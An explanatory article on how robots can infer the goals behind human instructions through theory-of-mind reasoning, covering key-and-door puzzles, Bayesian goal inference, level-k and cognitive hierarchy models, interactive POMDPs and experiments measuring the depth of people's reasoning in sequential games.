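# How robots infer the goals behind human instructions using theory-of-mind reasoning

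## What theory of mind is, and why an instruction says less than the speaker wants

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict or interpret behaviour. People rely on it whenever they give or follow an instruction, because a speaker usually puts only part of what she wants into words and expects the listener to infer the rest. A robot that takes instructions from people has the same task as a human listener. Psychologists, linguists, economists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem, often with little contact between fields.

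### A request for a red key

A small puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems makes the problem simple enough to calculate. A person and a robot share a grid with walls, locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one particular gem, and the robot does not know which. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) gave human volunteers the following rules. Both players see the whole map at all times. Either can pick up keys and unlock doors, but only the person can collect a gem. A key opens a door of its own colour and disappears after one use. One player can hand a key to the other when they stand next to each other.

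Now the person walks towards a locked red door and says, "Can you pass me the red key?"

That request can be ambiguous, meaning it has several plausible readings, or incomplete, meaning it omits something necessary. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) takes this distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. The request is ambiguous in one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, where the map holds three red keys and the robot has to work out which one the person means. It is incomplete in one of Saad and colleagues' puzzles, where there is only one red key but the person doesn't mention a yellow door that also stands between her and the gem. A request can easily be both, for example when there are several red keys and an unmentioned second door.

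In the Saad puzzle, a listener can use the map to infer what the speaker left unsaid. Two of the four gems lie on open paths and need no key. A third is behind a yellow door. Only the fourth is behind a red door, and a yellow door blocks the corridor after it. Someone who walks up to the red door and asks for the red key is almost certainly after that gem, so the robot should bring the yellow key too.

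Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the speaker doesn't ask for both keys because long utterances take effort. On their account, she has a plan in mind for herself and the robot, mentions a few prominent steps, and leaves the robot to infer the others from the situation. People speak this way all the time. If someone says "Can you hold that door?", listeners understand that she means the door ahead of her, not the one she has just walked past. In the same group's household simulation, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives without saying that she wants three of each.

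### Words, object, intention and goal

The principal is the person who gives the instruction and whose goal the robot should serve. The assistant is the robot or software agent that receives the instruction. A belief is something the principal takes to be true, whether or not it is. A desire is anything she would like to be the case, including things she will never act on. Her goal is the state of the world she wants to reach, which in the puzzle means holding one particular gem. Her intention is the plan she has adopted to reach that goal, including the assistant's part in it. In the puzzle, she plans for the robot to bring the keys so that she can open the doors and walk to the gem.

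An assistant can understand every word of an instruction and still bring the wrong object. Asked to pass a red key, it may bring one from the far side of the map when the principal needed the one that fits her route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system with this defect for comparison. It picks at random among the objects that match the description.

A robot can also get the object right and miss the intention. Suppose it brings the correct red key, hands it over and stops. The principal opens the red door, then reaches the yellow door and has no key for it. The robot identified the key she mentioned, but her plan needed a second one.

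A robot can infer the right intention but the wrong goal. In another puzzle by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the principal goes to pick up a red key herself and asks the robot for a yellow one. Three gems on the left of the map remain plausible goals, and the yellow key on that side is the sensible one to fetch for all of them. A robot that settled on the wrong gem would still fetch the right key. Its mistake would show only later, if it went on unasked to open a door on the way to that gem.

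The border between intention and goal is admittedly less sharp than the others. A complete plan ends at its goal, so anyone who knew the whole plan would know the goal as well. In practice an assistant works out the next few steps, and several goals may share those steps. This matters for testing, because a robot that delivers the right key has not thereby shown that it knew what the key was for. Both research groups score the inferred goal separately from the help. (What Saad and colleagues call "intent accuracy" is, in the terms used here, accuracy about the goal.)

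### From a chimpanzee to a misplaced object

The phrase "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who assumes them can predict what others will do.

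Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, then had her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. In one tape, which closely resembled the robot's situation, a man was trying to get out of a locked cage, and the correct photograph showed a key. Sarah made no errors on this tape or the three others in its set. She could not have been matching shapes, because a key looks nothing like a man in a cage. When she had to choose among intact, twisted and broken versions of each solution, she made one error in twelve. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she understood what the man was trying to do.

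A sceptic can reply that Sarah had often watched her trainers at work and was completing familiar sequences, or that she chose what she would have done in the man's place. The second explanation fits badly with the finding that her choices depended on who the person was. She chose good outcomes for her favourite trainer eight times out of eight, but only twice out of eight for a man she showed no affection for. The evidence about belief was much weaker. When the tapes showed an adult and a four-year-old facing the same tasks, Sarah picked the correct solution equally often for both, which gives no sign that she credited them with different knowledge. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that such work with apes had made no substantial progress on whether they have concepts such as "want" and "know".

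Testing whether someone can reason about another person's beliefs is hard because most beliefs are true. If a man thinks the key is in the box and it is, an observer can predict where he will look just by knowing where the key is. Psychologists therefore turned to false beliefs. In the task that Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 (abstract reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*), children aged three to nine followed a story in which a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while he is away. The children were then asked where he would look when he came back. A child who names the first location has separated the character's belief from her own knowledge. Children can do this by about age four, according to Leslie (1994). Younger children typically name the object's actual location.

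A household robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the principal leaves a red key on the table, and someone puts it in a drawer while she is out. When she returns, she asks for "the key on the table". A robot that assumes she knows everything it knows will find no object that fits her description. If the robot instead keeps a separate record of what she has seen, it can bring her the key from the drawer.

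In the Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle, both players always see the whole map, so the principal is never mistaken about where a key is. Playing well is therefore evidence that a system can attribute goals and plans, but only weak evidence that it can attribute beliefs.

### Orders of attribution

People also attribute thoughts about thoughts. The order of an attribution is the number of nested mental states it contains, not counting the "I believe" of whoever makes it. If the robot believes of the principal that "she wants the red key by the door", the attribution is first order. "She thinks I know which red key she needs" is second order, because it places the robot's knowledge inside her belief. The study *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* examined second-order attributions in children aged five to ten. People can nest mental states further, but this soon becomes difficult. Premack and Woodruff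 suggested in passing, without measuring it, that the human limit is about four steps.

Researchers disagree about how many orders of theory of mind an assistant needs. Saad and colleagues hold that first-order reasoning is often enough when two parties cooperate, and that higher orders are needed mostly for persuasion, negotiation and deception. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that researchers who study how people and machines model each other argue instead that a machine needs at least second-order models.

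### Bayes' rule

An assistant that cannot be sure of the goal can still hold some goals more likely than others, and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Cuzzolin describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way to handle this uncertainty. They rest on Bayes' rule. In words: to find how probable a goal is after some evidence, take how probable it was before, multiply by how probable the evidence would be if that were the goal, and divide by the same product added up over all the possible goals. In symbols, with *g* for a goal and *e* for the evidence:

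P(*g* | *e*) = P(*e* | *g*) × P(*g*) / Σ P(*e* | *g′*) × P(*g′*)

P(*g*) is the prior, P(*e* | *g*) is the likelihood, and P(*g* | *e*) is the posterior. The sum runs over every possible goal *g′*.

Suppose a map has two gems beyond the red door. The near gem is directly behind it, and the far gem is behind a second, yellow door. Before the principal speaks, the robot gives each gem a prior of 0.5. She then asks for only the red key. To use invented figures, suppose a person who wanted the near gem would say this 90% of the time, and a person who wanted the far gem would say it 60% of the time, since she might have asked for both keys. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the near gem and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the far one. These sum to 0.75, so the posterior for the far gem is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. The request has made the far gem somewhat less likely, but it is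 still a substantial possibility.

The prior can reverse that conclusion. If the robot knew that this person had gone for the far gem in three of four rounds, it could start with probabilities of 0.75 for the far gem and 0.25 for the near one. After the same request, the probability of the far gem would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225), or two thirds.

Bayes' rule itself is uncontroversial. The difficulty is in specifying the likelihoods, which describe how a person with a given goal would act and speak. These are assumptions about the person's mind, and if they are wrong, the posterior will be wrong even when it is calculated correctly.

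### Why the depth of reasoning matters

The figure of 60% assumes that the principal expects the robot to look at the map, notice the yellow door and bring the second key without being told. If she instead expects it to fetch only what she names, she would almost certainly ask for both keys when she wanted the far gem, so the chance that she asks for the red one alone drops to, say, 10%. With equal priors, the posterior for the far gem is then 0.05 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.1 instead of 0.4. The posterior falls, even though the map and the words are the same, because the principal expects less reasoning from the robot.

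So to interpret a person, a robot must assume, explicitly or implicitly, how far that person reasons about it. Game theorists sort players by a similar depth in what they call level-k reasoning. If the assistant overestimates what she expects of it, it may fetch a yellow key she doesn't need. If it underestimates what she expects, it leaves the key where it is, and she gets stuck at the second door.

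This partly settles the dispute over orders of reasoning. To tell the two kinds of principal apart, a robot needs a second-order attribution, such as "she thinks I know about the yellow door". But a designer can also fix the answer in advance by building a single kind of principal into the likelihoods, so that first-order reasoning is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do roughly this. Their model assumes the principal plans for both players and expects the assistant to do its share, so the robot needs no nested reasoning about what each thinks of the other. The simplification seems reasonable for two partners who share a goal and a map, but it is still an assumption about depth of reasoning, and it will mislead the robot whenever the person at the red door expects less of the robot than the model assumes.

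## Levels of reasoning about other minds

How the robot interprets the request from the person at the red door depends on how much reasoning she expects it to do. Game theorists measure depth of reasoning in levels, a scale they developed for games in which each player gains by predicting the others.

A level-0 player does not reason about the other players. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response, which is the choice with the highest expected payoff if that assumption is right. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level-1, and in general a level-k player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is level-(k−1). *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) traces the model to experimental work by Rosemarie Nagel and by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in the mid-1990s.

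### The guessing game

Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100 without conferring. Whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

If level-0 players pick at random, with every number equally likely, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, which is 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, so she guesses 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8, level 4 gives 9.9, and level 10 gives about 0.9. The general formula is 50 × (2/3)^*k*. (It ignores the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which in a group of twenty lowers the level-1 guess by about half a point.)

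The guesses approach 0 without reaching it. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where no player could do better by changing just her own guess. Another argument leads to 0 without assuming a level-0 player. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should guess above 67. If everyone realizes that, nobody should guess above about 44, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0.

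Real groups stop reasoning well before they reach 0. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that the average guess typically lies between 20 and 35. When the average is 30, the target is 20, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 loses to anyone who guessed 22.

### Expecting a mixture of players

In level-k models, a level-4 player is certain that everyone else is level-3, which is odd because she had to work through levels 0, 1 and 2 herself to get there. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer et al., each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. She knows their true relative proportions, and her only mistake is to think that nobody else reasons as deeply as she does.

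The model needs a distribution of levels. Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level *k* is

f(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!

Here τ (tau) is the average level in the population. They chose this form because each further step puts more load on working memory, so the share at level *k*, relative to the share at level *k* − 1, should shrink as *k* grows. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is τ/*k*. Using a single parameter reduces accuracy only slightly. When they let the share at each level up to 7 vary freely, the fit (measured by log-likelihood) improved by less than 1% in four of five data sets.

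If τ = 1.5, 22.3% of players are level-0 and 33.5% are level-1. A level-2 player believes only these two kinds exist, so she rescales their shares to total 100%, which gives 22.3 / (22.3 + 33.5) = 40% level-0 and 60% level-1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. In the level-k model, she would guess 22.2.

| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
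|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The last column levels off near 22.3 and never reaches 0, however many steps a player reasons. High-level players already have a nearly accurate picture of the population, so another step gains them almost nothing. In the level-k model, reasoning further can make a player's guess worse. If the same share of players at each level made the level-k guesses, the average would be 30.3 and the target 20.2, so the level-2 players would beat everyone who reasoned further.

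This argument does not settle which model describes people better, since Camerer and colleagues concede that the level-k version fits their data about as well. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) later fitted many models to part of the data from ten published experiments and scored them on the rest. Their best models let players make mistakes, more often when a mistake reduces the payoff only slightly. Among two-parameter models of this kind, the one with cognitive hierarchy beliefs predicted the unseen choices better than the matching level-k model. They had an earlier hint of this in a level-k model with errors, where the fitted level-2 players treated level-1 players as far more erratic than they really were. This fits with level-2 players allowing for some level-0 players among the others.

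Both models assume that a player never expects others to reason as deeply as she does. Camerer and colleagues defend this with psychological evidence that people overrate their relative skill. The assumption is plausible for a contest but much less so for a request for help, since a person who asks for a key may well expect her helper to think as far ahead as she does.

### How large is τ?

Camerer and colleagues first estimated τ from 24 sets of guessing-game data. The estimates had a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61 (their results table swaps the two labels). They then estimated τ for matrix games with two to four options, games whose equilibrium is to randomise, and games in which firms decide whether to enter a market. The 60 estimates from these games had a median of 1.55, and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. When they fitted a single τ to all the games in a data set, it ranged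 from 0.73 for market entry to 1.73 for one set of matrix games. They proposed 1.5 as a "good omnibus guess" for new games.

Estimates of τ vary widely around that guess. In guessing games with an equilibrium of 0, the estimate was 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for a group of eighty-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. For community-college students, it was 0.1 or below. In a version with a different equilibrium, raising the stakes from one dollar to four roughly doubled the estimate. So τ seems to describe a group of people in a particular game rather than a fixed property of human minds.

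Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate of τ is much lower. Their pooled data from 142 two-player games put it between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. Only one small, unusual data set out of ten supported a value near 1.5. Most of the games offered just three options, which might hide deeper reasoning, so they checked the four games with more than five options. The median estimate for those games was even lower, at 0.22.

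A τ of 0.73 implies that nearly half of all players are level-0, which is hard to believe. The estimate may be high partly because the Poisson version assumes that only level-0 players choose erratically, so it counts a careful player's mistake as evidence of a level-0 player. But this can't account for the whole result, because Wright and Leyton-Brown still put 32% of players at level-0 in a model that allows for errors separately. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that estimates of the level-0 share are usually zero or small, and that level-0 players may exist only in the minds of level-1 players. Wright and Leyton-Brown answer that some of the studies behind this view fixed the share at zero in advance.

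The disagreement matters for applying these models to robots. If a third of people sometimes act without considering the other party, a robot that assumes people choose every word with its reasoning in mind will misread them. But the games involved one-off choices and no conversation, so they cannot show how often people do this when giving instructions.

Researchers keep using 1.5 for lack of a better value. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses it to generate benchmark predictions for 1,500 new games, citing the lack of human data from those games to support another value.

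### Beliefs about beliefs that change over time

The guessing game ends after one choice, but a person and a robot who share a kitchen keep watching each other, and every action is new evidence. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents the interactive POMDP, a planning model for such cases. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses actions based on their expected reward over time.

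In the interactive version, the first agent is also uncertain about other agents. Each possible state combines a physical situation with a model of the other agent. An intentional model contains what the other agent believes, wants, can do and can observe. A subintentional model predicts the other agent's behaviour without any of this, for example with a simple automaton.

Suppose the principal left a yellow key on the table, someone put it in a drawer, and the robot does not know whether she noticed. In two of its candidate models she wants the far gem, but in the first she believes the key is on the table and in the second she believes it is in the drawer. When she walks towards the table, the robot works out what a person with each model's beliefs and goals would do, and raises the probability of the models that predicted the walk. It also works out how her action and its own have changed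 the physical world. Then it revises the beliefs inside each model. Once she reaches the table she will see that the key is gone, so even in the first model she will no longer believe it is there.

At nesting level 1, each candidate model includes beliefs only about the physical world. At level 2, each also includes beliefs about the robot, so the robot can represent that she thinks it doesn't know about the drawer. The nesting has to stop at some level, and *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes the finitely nested models as the computable counterparts of the general framework.

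Each additional level multiplies the work. To predict what a candidate will do, the robot has to solve that candidate's own planning problem. If she has her own set of candidate models of the robot, it has to solve all of those first. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that with *M* models at each level and *l* levels of nesting, the robot has to solve on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. Twelve candidates (four gems times three places where she may think the key is) mean 12 problems at one level of nesting, 144 at two and 1,728 at three. A single POMDP can already be hard to solve. The candidates also multiply over time, because each one might have observed several different things at each step.

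Researchers therefore use approximations, such as tracking a random sample of models instead of all of them. Progress with larger groups was slow for the first ten years. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) cites one agent planning among four others as the best result known to its authors for problems without special structure. For a robot with a single principal, the depth of nesting is a more pressing limit than the number of agents. A designer who adds a level of nesting has to give the robot fewer candidate goals or use a coarser approximation.

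### Levels and orders

Both of these scales and the orders of theory of mind count depth, but they start from different places. Orders count only the mental states that a player attributes to others. A level-1 player in the guessing game believes that the others will pick numbers at random, which she can predict without attributing any mental state to them. A level-2 player believes that the others expect random guesses, which is a first-order attribution. A level-3 player believes that the others think their opponents expect random guesses, which is a second-order attribution. So from level 1 upwards, the order is one less than the level.

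A level-0 agent in an interactive POMDP resembles a level-1 player in the level-k model, because it already plans but treats other agents' actions as noise in the environment. Level numbers in interactive POMDPs therefore match the order of theory-of-mind reasoning.

| What the player assumes about the others | Level-k label | Interactive POMDP label | Order of theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and does not plan around them | 0 | none (a subintentional model) | 0 |
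| They behave like random noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They have beliefs and goals | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| They have beliefs about other players' beliefs | 3 | 2 | 2 |

This difference can easily confuse readers when two papers both report "level 2". In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), which uses an interactive POMDP, level 2 covers the partner's inferences about the agent's thinking about the partner. In the guessing game, only a level-3 player reasons this way. The mapping also assumes that level-0 behaviour is mindless. If level-0 players choose their favourite numbers, even a level-1 player may be attributing a preference. If so, each order in the table rises by one.

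A deeper reason to keep level and order apart is that a level describes a choice, and a player can arrive at the same choice without thinking about anyone's mind. Someone who knows the formula can multiply 50 by two-thirds three times and write down 14.8, the same guess as a level-3 player. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) also describes fictitious play, an early method from game theory in which a player predicts others purely from how often they have made each choice. If past guesses averaged 22.2, she takes two-thirds of that and gets 14.8 too, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

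*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives an example from simulated players. The language model GPT-4o and a simple learning rule that states no beliefs each guessed 11.2 on average, which converts to level 3.69, but GPT-4o's written explanations contained only 2.27 nested beliefs on average. Even the 3.69 is a doubtful measure of reasoning depth, because the lower number always wins in this two-player game, so every player from level 1 upwards should guess 0.

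A low level is equally weak evidence of shallow thinking. A game theorist playing against beginners does well to guess around 22, even if she could reason through many more steps. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people mostly stop early because they don't expect others to go further, though they admit that the evidence is inconclusive. Camerer and colleagues put more weight on the limits of working memory. Until this is settled, a player's level is best read as one step more than she expected of the others.

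### What a level-0 player does

Every guess in these calculations depends on the starting figure of 50. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) defines both models with level-0 behaviour as an input the modeller must supply. Camerer and colleagues call uniformly random level-0 behaviour a "placeholder assumption", but they also had a statistical reason to use it. Their fitting method multiplies together the predicted probabilities of all the choices people made, so a single choice with a predicted probability of zero would make the whole product zero, even if the model fit the other choices well. Random level-0 players prevent this by giving every option some probability.

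If level-0 players prefer large numbers and average 75 instead of 50, the guesses at every higher level also rise by half in both models (again with τ = 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy).

| Level | Level-k, level-0 average 50 | Level-k, level-0 average 75 | Cognitive hierarchy, level-0 average 50 | Cognitive hierarchy, level-0 average 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
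| 3 | 14.8 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 35.9 |

Someone who guesses 33.3 is a level-1 player under the first assumption and, in the level-k model, a level-2 player under the second. The analyst's change of assumption about level-0 players, who don't reason about others, raises both the inferred level and the order of theory of mind by one. Individual players may also differ in the level-0 average they assume. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) gives each player her own assumed average, and describes assuming that all players share one correct value as a common simplification.

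Experimenters can narrow down the level-0 average by changing the game's target. If the target is half the average guess instead of two-thirds, a level-0 average of 50 predicts guesses of 25 and 12.5 at levels 1 and 2, while a level-0 average of 75 predicts 37.5 and 18.75. Crawford and colleagues report that in experiments with different targets, people's guesses cluster at the values that follow from 50, which supports the usual assumption for this game.

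The random level-0 player does worse in other games. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) replaces it with a player who follows simple rules about payoffs, such as favouring the option with the best possible outcome, the best worst case, the fairest possible result, or the highest payoff if both players choose the same option. None of these rules requires predicting what the other player will do. This change greatly improved the predictions of both level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, which the paper presents as strong evidence that non-strategic behaviour really occurs. When options have eye-catching labels, modellers often assume that level-0 players pick the most prominent one.

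Models of communication need yet another starting point, because a listener would learn nothing from a randomly chosen sentence. Crawford and colleagues describe models in which a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes what she hears. Models of how listeners interpret speakers similarly begin with a listener who considers only the literal meaning of the words.

In the red door example, this choice of starting point can affect which gem a level-2 robot thinks the principal wants, even though the robot's depth of reasoning stays the same. If a level-0 robot fetches exactly what she names, a level-1 principal who wants the far gem asks for both keys, so a level-2 robot that hears only "the red key" infers that she wants the near one. If a level-0 robot instead routinely brings any other key needed beyond the red door, the level-1 principal can ask for the red key whichever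 gem she wants, and the level-2 robot learns little from her request about which gem that is.

People who share a goal may not reason in levels at all. Crawford and colleagues discuss coordination experiments in which some results look more like "team reasoning", where each player picks the rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the principal plans for herself and the robot together. A team reasoner asks what the two of them should do, so she needs no level-0 player to start from. This works only if the other party reasons the same way, and a principal who has never met the robot has little reason to expect that.

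## How the depth of people's reasoning is measured

A robot can only infer how much reasoning a principal expects from it from her words and actions. Experimenters who study strategic games similarly have to infer how deeply a player reasons from her choices. This works only if people who reason to different depths would choose differently, and in many games they would choose the same option. For example, if one option is best whatever the other player does, a level-1 player and a level-5 player will both take it, so the experimenter learns nothing about how deeply either one reasons.

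The guessing game can distinguish levels of reasoning because each level leads to a different guess. Rosemarie Nagel published the best-known experiments with it in 1995. In her experiments and later ones, many people guessed 33 and fewer guessed 22 or below, according to *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games* by Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018). Verbrugge and colleagues take a guess of 33 to mean that the player has not considered the other players' perspective, which the conversion between levels and orders also implies.

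A single guess is weak evidence of how deeply a person reasons, though. Someone may guess 33 only because it is a third of 100, and a guess of 28 falls between two levels. With a long series of small games, the experimenter can observe many choices per person and see whether that person's reasoning changes.

### A game with three decisions

The psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang introduced such a series in 2002. Two players move through four cells, A to D, each of which holds points for both players. The game starts in A, where the first player either stops or moves on to B. At B the second player has the same choice, and at C the first player chooses again. When the game stops, each player collects her points from that cell. Each wants as many points as possible for herself and gains nothing from beating the other.

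In this example, the payoffs make first-order and second-order reasoners choose differently:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses whether to stop | First player | Second player | First player | Nobody (the game ends) |
| Points for the first player | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Points for the second player | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

To decide whether to leave A, the first player has to predict what her opponent will do at B. If she uses first-order reasoning, she recognizes that he wants points and would get 4 at C but only 2 at B. She leaves A because she expects him to move to C, where she can then move to D and collect 4 points herself.

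If she reasons to second order, she considers what he thinks she will do at C. He can see that she prefers the 4 points in D to the 3 in C, and D gives him only 1, so he will stop at B and keep his 2 points. That would leave her with 1, so she stays in A and keeps 2. Against an opponent who looks this far ahead, a first-order reasoner gets one point less.

The first player's move doesn't fully reveal her reasoning, because a player who ignores her opponent and heads for her own 4 points also leaves A. Hedden and Zhang therefore learned more by asking players to state a prediction about B before they moved. Some other payoffs don't distinguish the orders of reasoning at all. If the second player has 2 points in B and only 1 in C, and the first player would clearly stop at C, he stays in B whether or not he thinks about her last move. Hedden and Zhang included a few such games to catch people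 who were not paying attention.

In *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012) reanalysed one of the 2002 experiments. Students played 24 training games and then 40 test games, 32 of which distinguished first-order from second-order predictions. Each student believed she was playing another student, but her opponent was a program that always took her last move into account. The researchers excluded a fifth of the students for poor answers on the easy games, leaving 28.

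These students mostly made first-order predictions at first and shifted towards second-order ones as they saw the results. Twelve of the 28 (43%) started with first-order predictions, switched to second-order ones during the test games and kept making them until the end. Many others never settled on second-order predictions. According to Verbrugge and colleagues, people in these experiments made correct second-order predictions in only 60% to 70% of games, even at the end.

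That average is hard to interpret because there are only two possible answers. In a game where first- and second-order reasoning give different answers, a consistent first-order reasoner is always wrong, while someone who guesses is right half the time. A score of 65% could therefore mean that 65% of the group reason to second order and the rest to first order, or that 30% reason to second order and 70% guess. Twelve students switched and never went back, which suggests that at least a large minority worked out the opponent's view.

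People found it harder to make a prediction than to act on it. They chose a move that contradicted their own prediction in only about one game in five at the start and about one in ten by the end.

### The same game from the other seat

People might make these errors because they cannot look three moves ahead, rather than because they struggle to reason about other minds. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having 36 other students play as the second player. These students had to decide what to do at B using the same calculation as before, predicting what would happen at C and judging whether that was better or worse than stopping. But the second player needs only a first-order attribution ("he wants the 4 points in D"), while the first player needs a second-order one ("he thinks I want the 4 points in D"). If the difficulty lay only in looking ahead, the two groups should have done equally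 well.

Over the first eight diagnostic games, the groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that people begin by overlooking the last move in either seat. After that, students in the first seat took the last move into account only about 0.65 times as often as students in the second. In the second seat, 64% of students switched to the deeper reasoning for good, compared with 43% in the first. The extra layer of attribution seems to add difficulty of its own. The ratio between the groups rose from 0.56 in the third set of four games to 0.71 in the eighth, so this difficulty may shrink with practice.

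The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups came from separate experiments, and the researchers excluded 28% of the students in the second seat but only 20% of those in the first. The answer about B was also a real move that could earn points for students in the second seat but only a prediction for those in the first, and people may think harder when points are at stake.

### Competition or simplicity

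Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young argued in 2012 that people reason more deeply than this by default, but that their depth of reasoning is hard to see in Hedden and Zhang's game. Verbrugge and colleagues describe two of the changes Goodie's team made to the game. Adding a military cover story without changing the payoffs had no effect. The team then made the game fixed-sum, so that one player's gain was always the other's loss, and in more than 90% of cases people made the choice that second-order reasoning requires.

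Goodie and colleagues took this as a sign that people find strictly competitive games more natural. But the result could also have occurred because the competitive game was simpler. When one player's gain is the other's loss, one number per cell is enough to show both players' payoffs, so people had to keep four numbers in mind instead of eight.

Verbrugge and colleagues offer a third explanation, that after enough games a person could notice a pattern in the right answers and stop thinking about her opponent. In the first two of Goodie and colleagues' experiments, all 40 games that tested for second-order reasoning had their payoffs in the same order. The first player's payoffs from A to D ranked 3, 2, 1, 4, and the second player wanted C, the worst outcome for the first. But at C the first player would move on to D to collect her 4. The second player foresees this and stops at B, so the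 first player does best to stay in A with her 3 every time.

Pattern-spotting takes time to develop, so it cannot explain correct answers in the first few critical games. High scores in those games would support Goodie and colleagues, while gradual improvement would support their critics. To separate the effect of competition from that of simplicity, an experimenter could keep the fixed-sum payoffs but display both players' numbers in every cell. If people still did well, competition would be the better explanation. Until someone makes these comparisons, the 90% figure shows that people can reliably make second-order choices in an easy setting, but not that competition makes them think harder.

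### Training, prompts and marbles

Verbrugge and colleagues kept the harder game, with separate payoffs for each player, and tried three ways of helping people with it. Their subjects were 93 first-year psychology students who knew that their opponent was a computer playing for its own points. Half trained on 24 games of the kind Hedden and Zhang had used, in which first-order reasoning is enough. The other half trained in steps, with four games with one decision, then eight with two, then eight with three decisions that required second-order reasoning.

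Everyone then played 64 test games in two blocks of 32. In the first block, half of the students had to predict the opponent's move before making their own. Some students saw the game as a grid of numbers, and others saw it as a marble rolling towards coloured trapdoors, with darker marbles in place of higher payoffs. To keep students from spotting patterns, the test games used 16 payoff structures, each only four times. Students still took an average of 8.5 seconds per game in the second block, which suggests that they were working out the answers.

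Students who had trained in steps chose correctly much more often. The marbles made no significant difference, although several students said afterwards that they had found them helpful. Students also did better while the researchers were prompting them, but most of that advantage disappeared in the next block, when the prompts stopped. Despite the initial gain, prompting is often counted as a failure, including in the paper's own summary.

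Students who trained in steps may have done better because they had practised the test games, not because the training built up gradually. They had already played eight games of exactly the type used in the test, with feedback, while the other students had played none. Adding a group that trained on the same hard games from the start would show whether the gradual build-up mattered. In either case, less than an hour of practice changed how deeply these students appeared to reason, so the depth measured in an experiment is not a fixed limit on what a person can do.

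Hedden and Zhang asked their students for a prediction in every game, which probably made them reason more deeply than they would have otherwise. Because the effect of prompts is temporary, people who play without being asked may do worse than the 60% to 70% reported earlier.

Some wrong moves did not come from shallow reasoning. Among the prompted students, the move contradicted the prediction in 191 of 1,504 games. In 122 of these, the student stopped at A. In the games where stopping was a mistake, it guaranteed her 3 points, while moving on would have earned her 4 if the opponent moved as expected and 1 or 2 if he did not. She may have worked out his best move correctly but not trusted him to make it. An experimenter who saw only her moves would record a failure of second-order reasoning.

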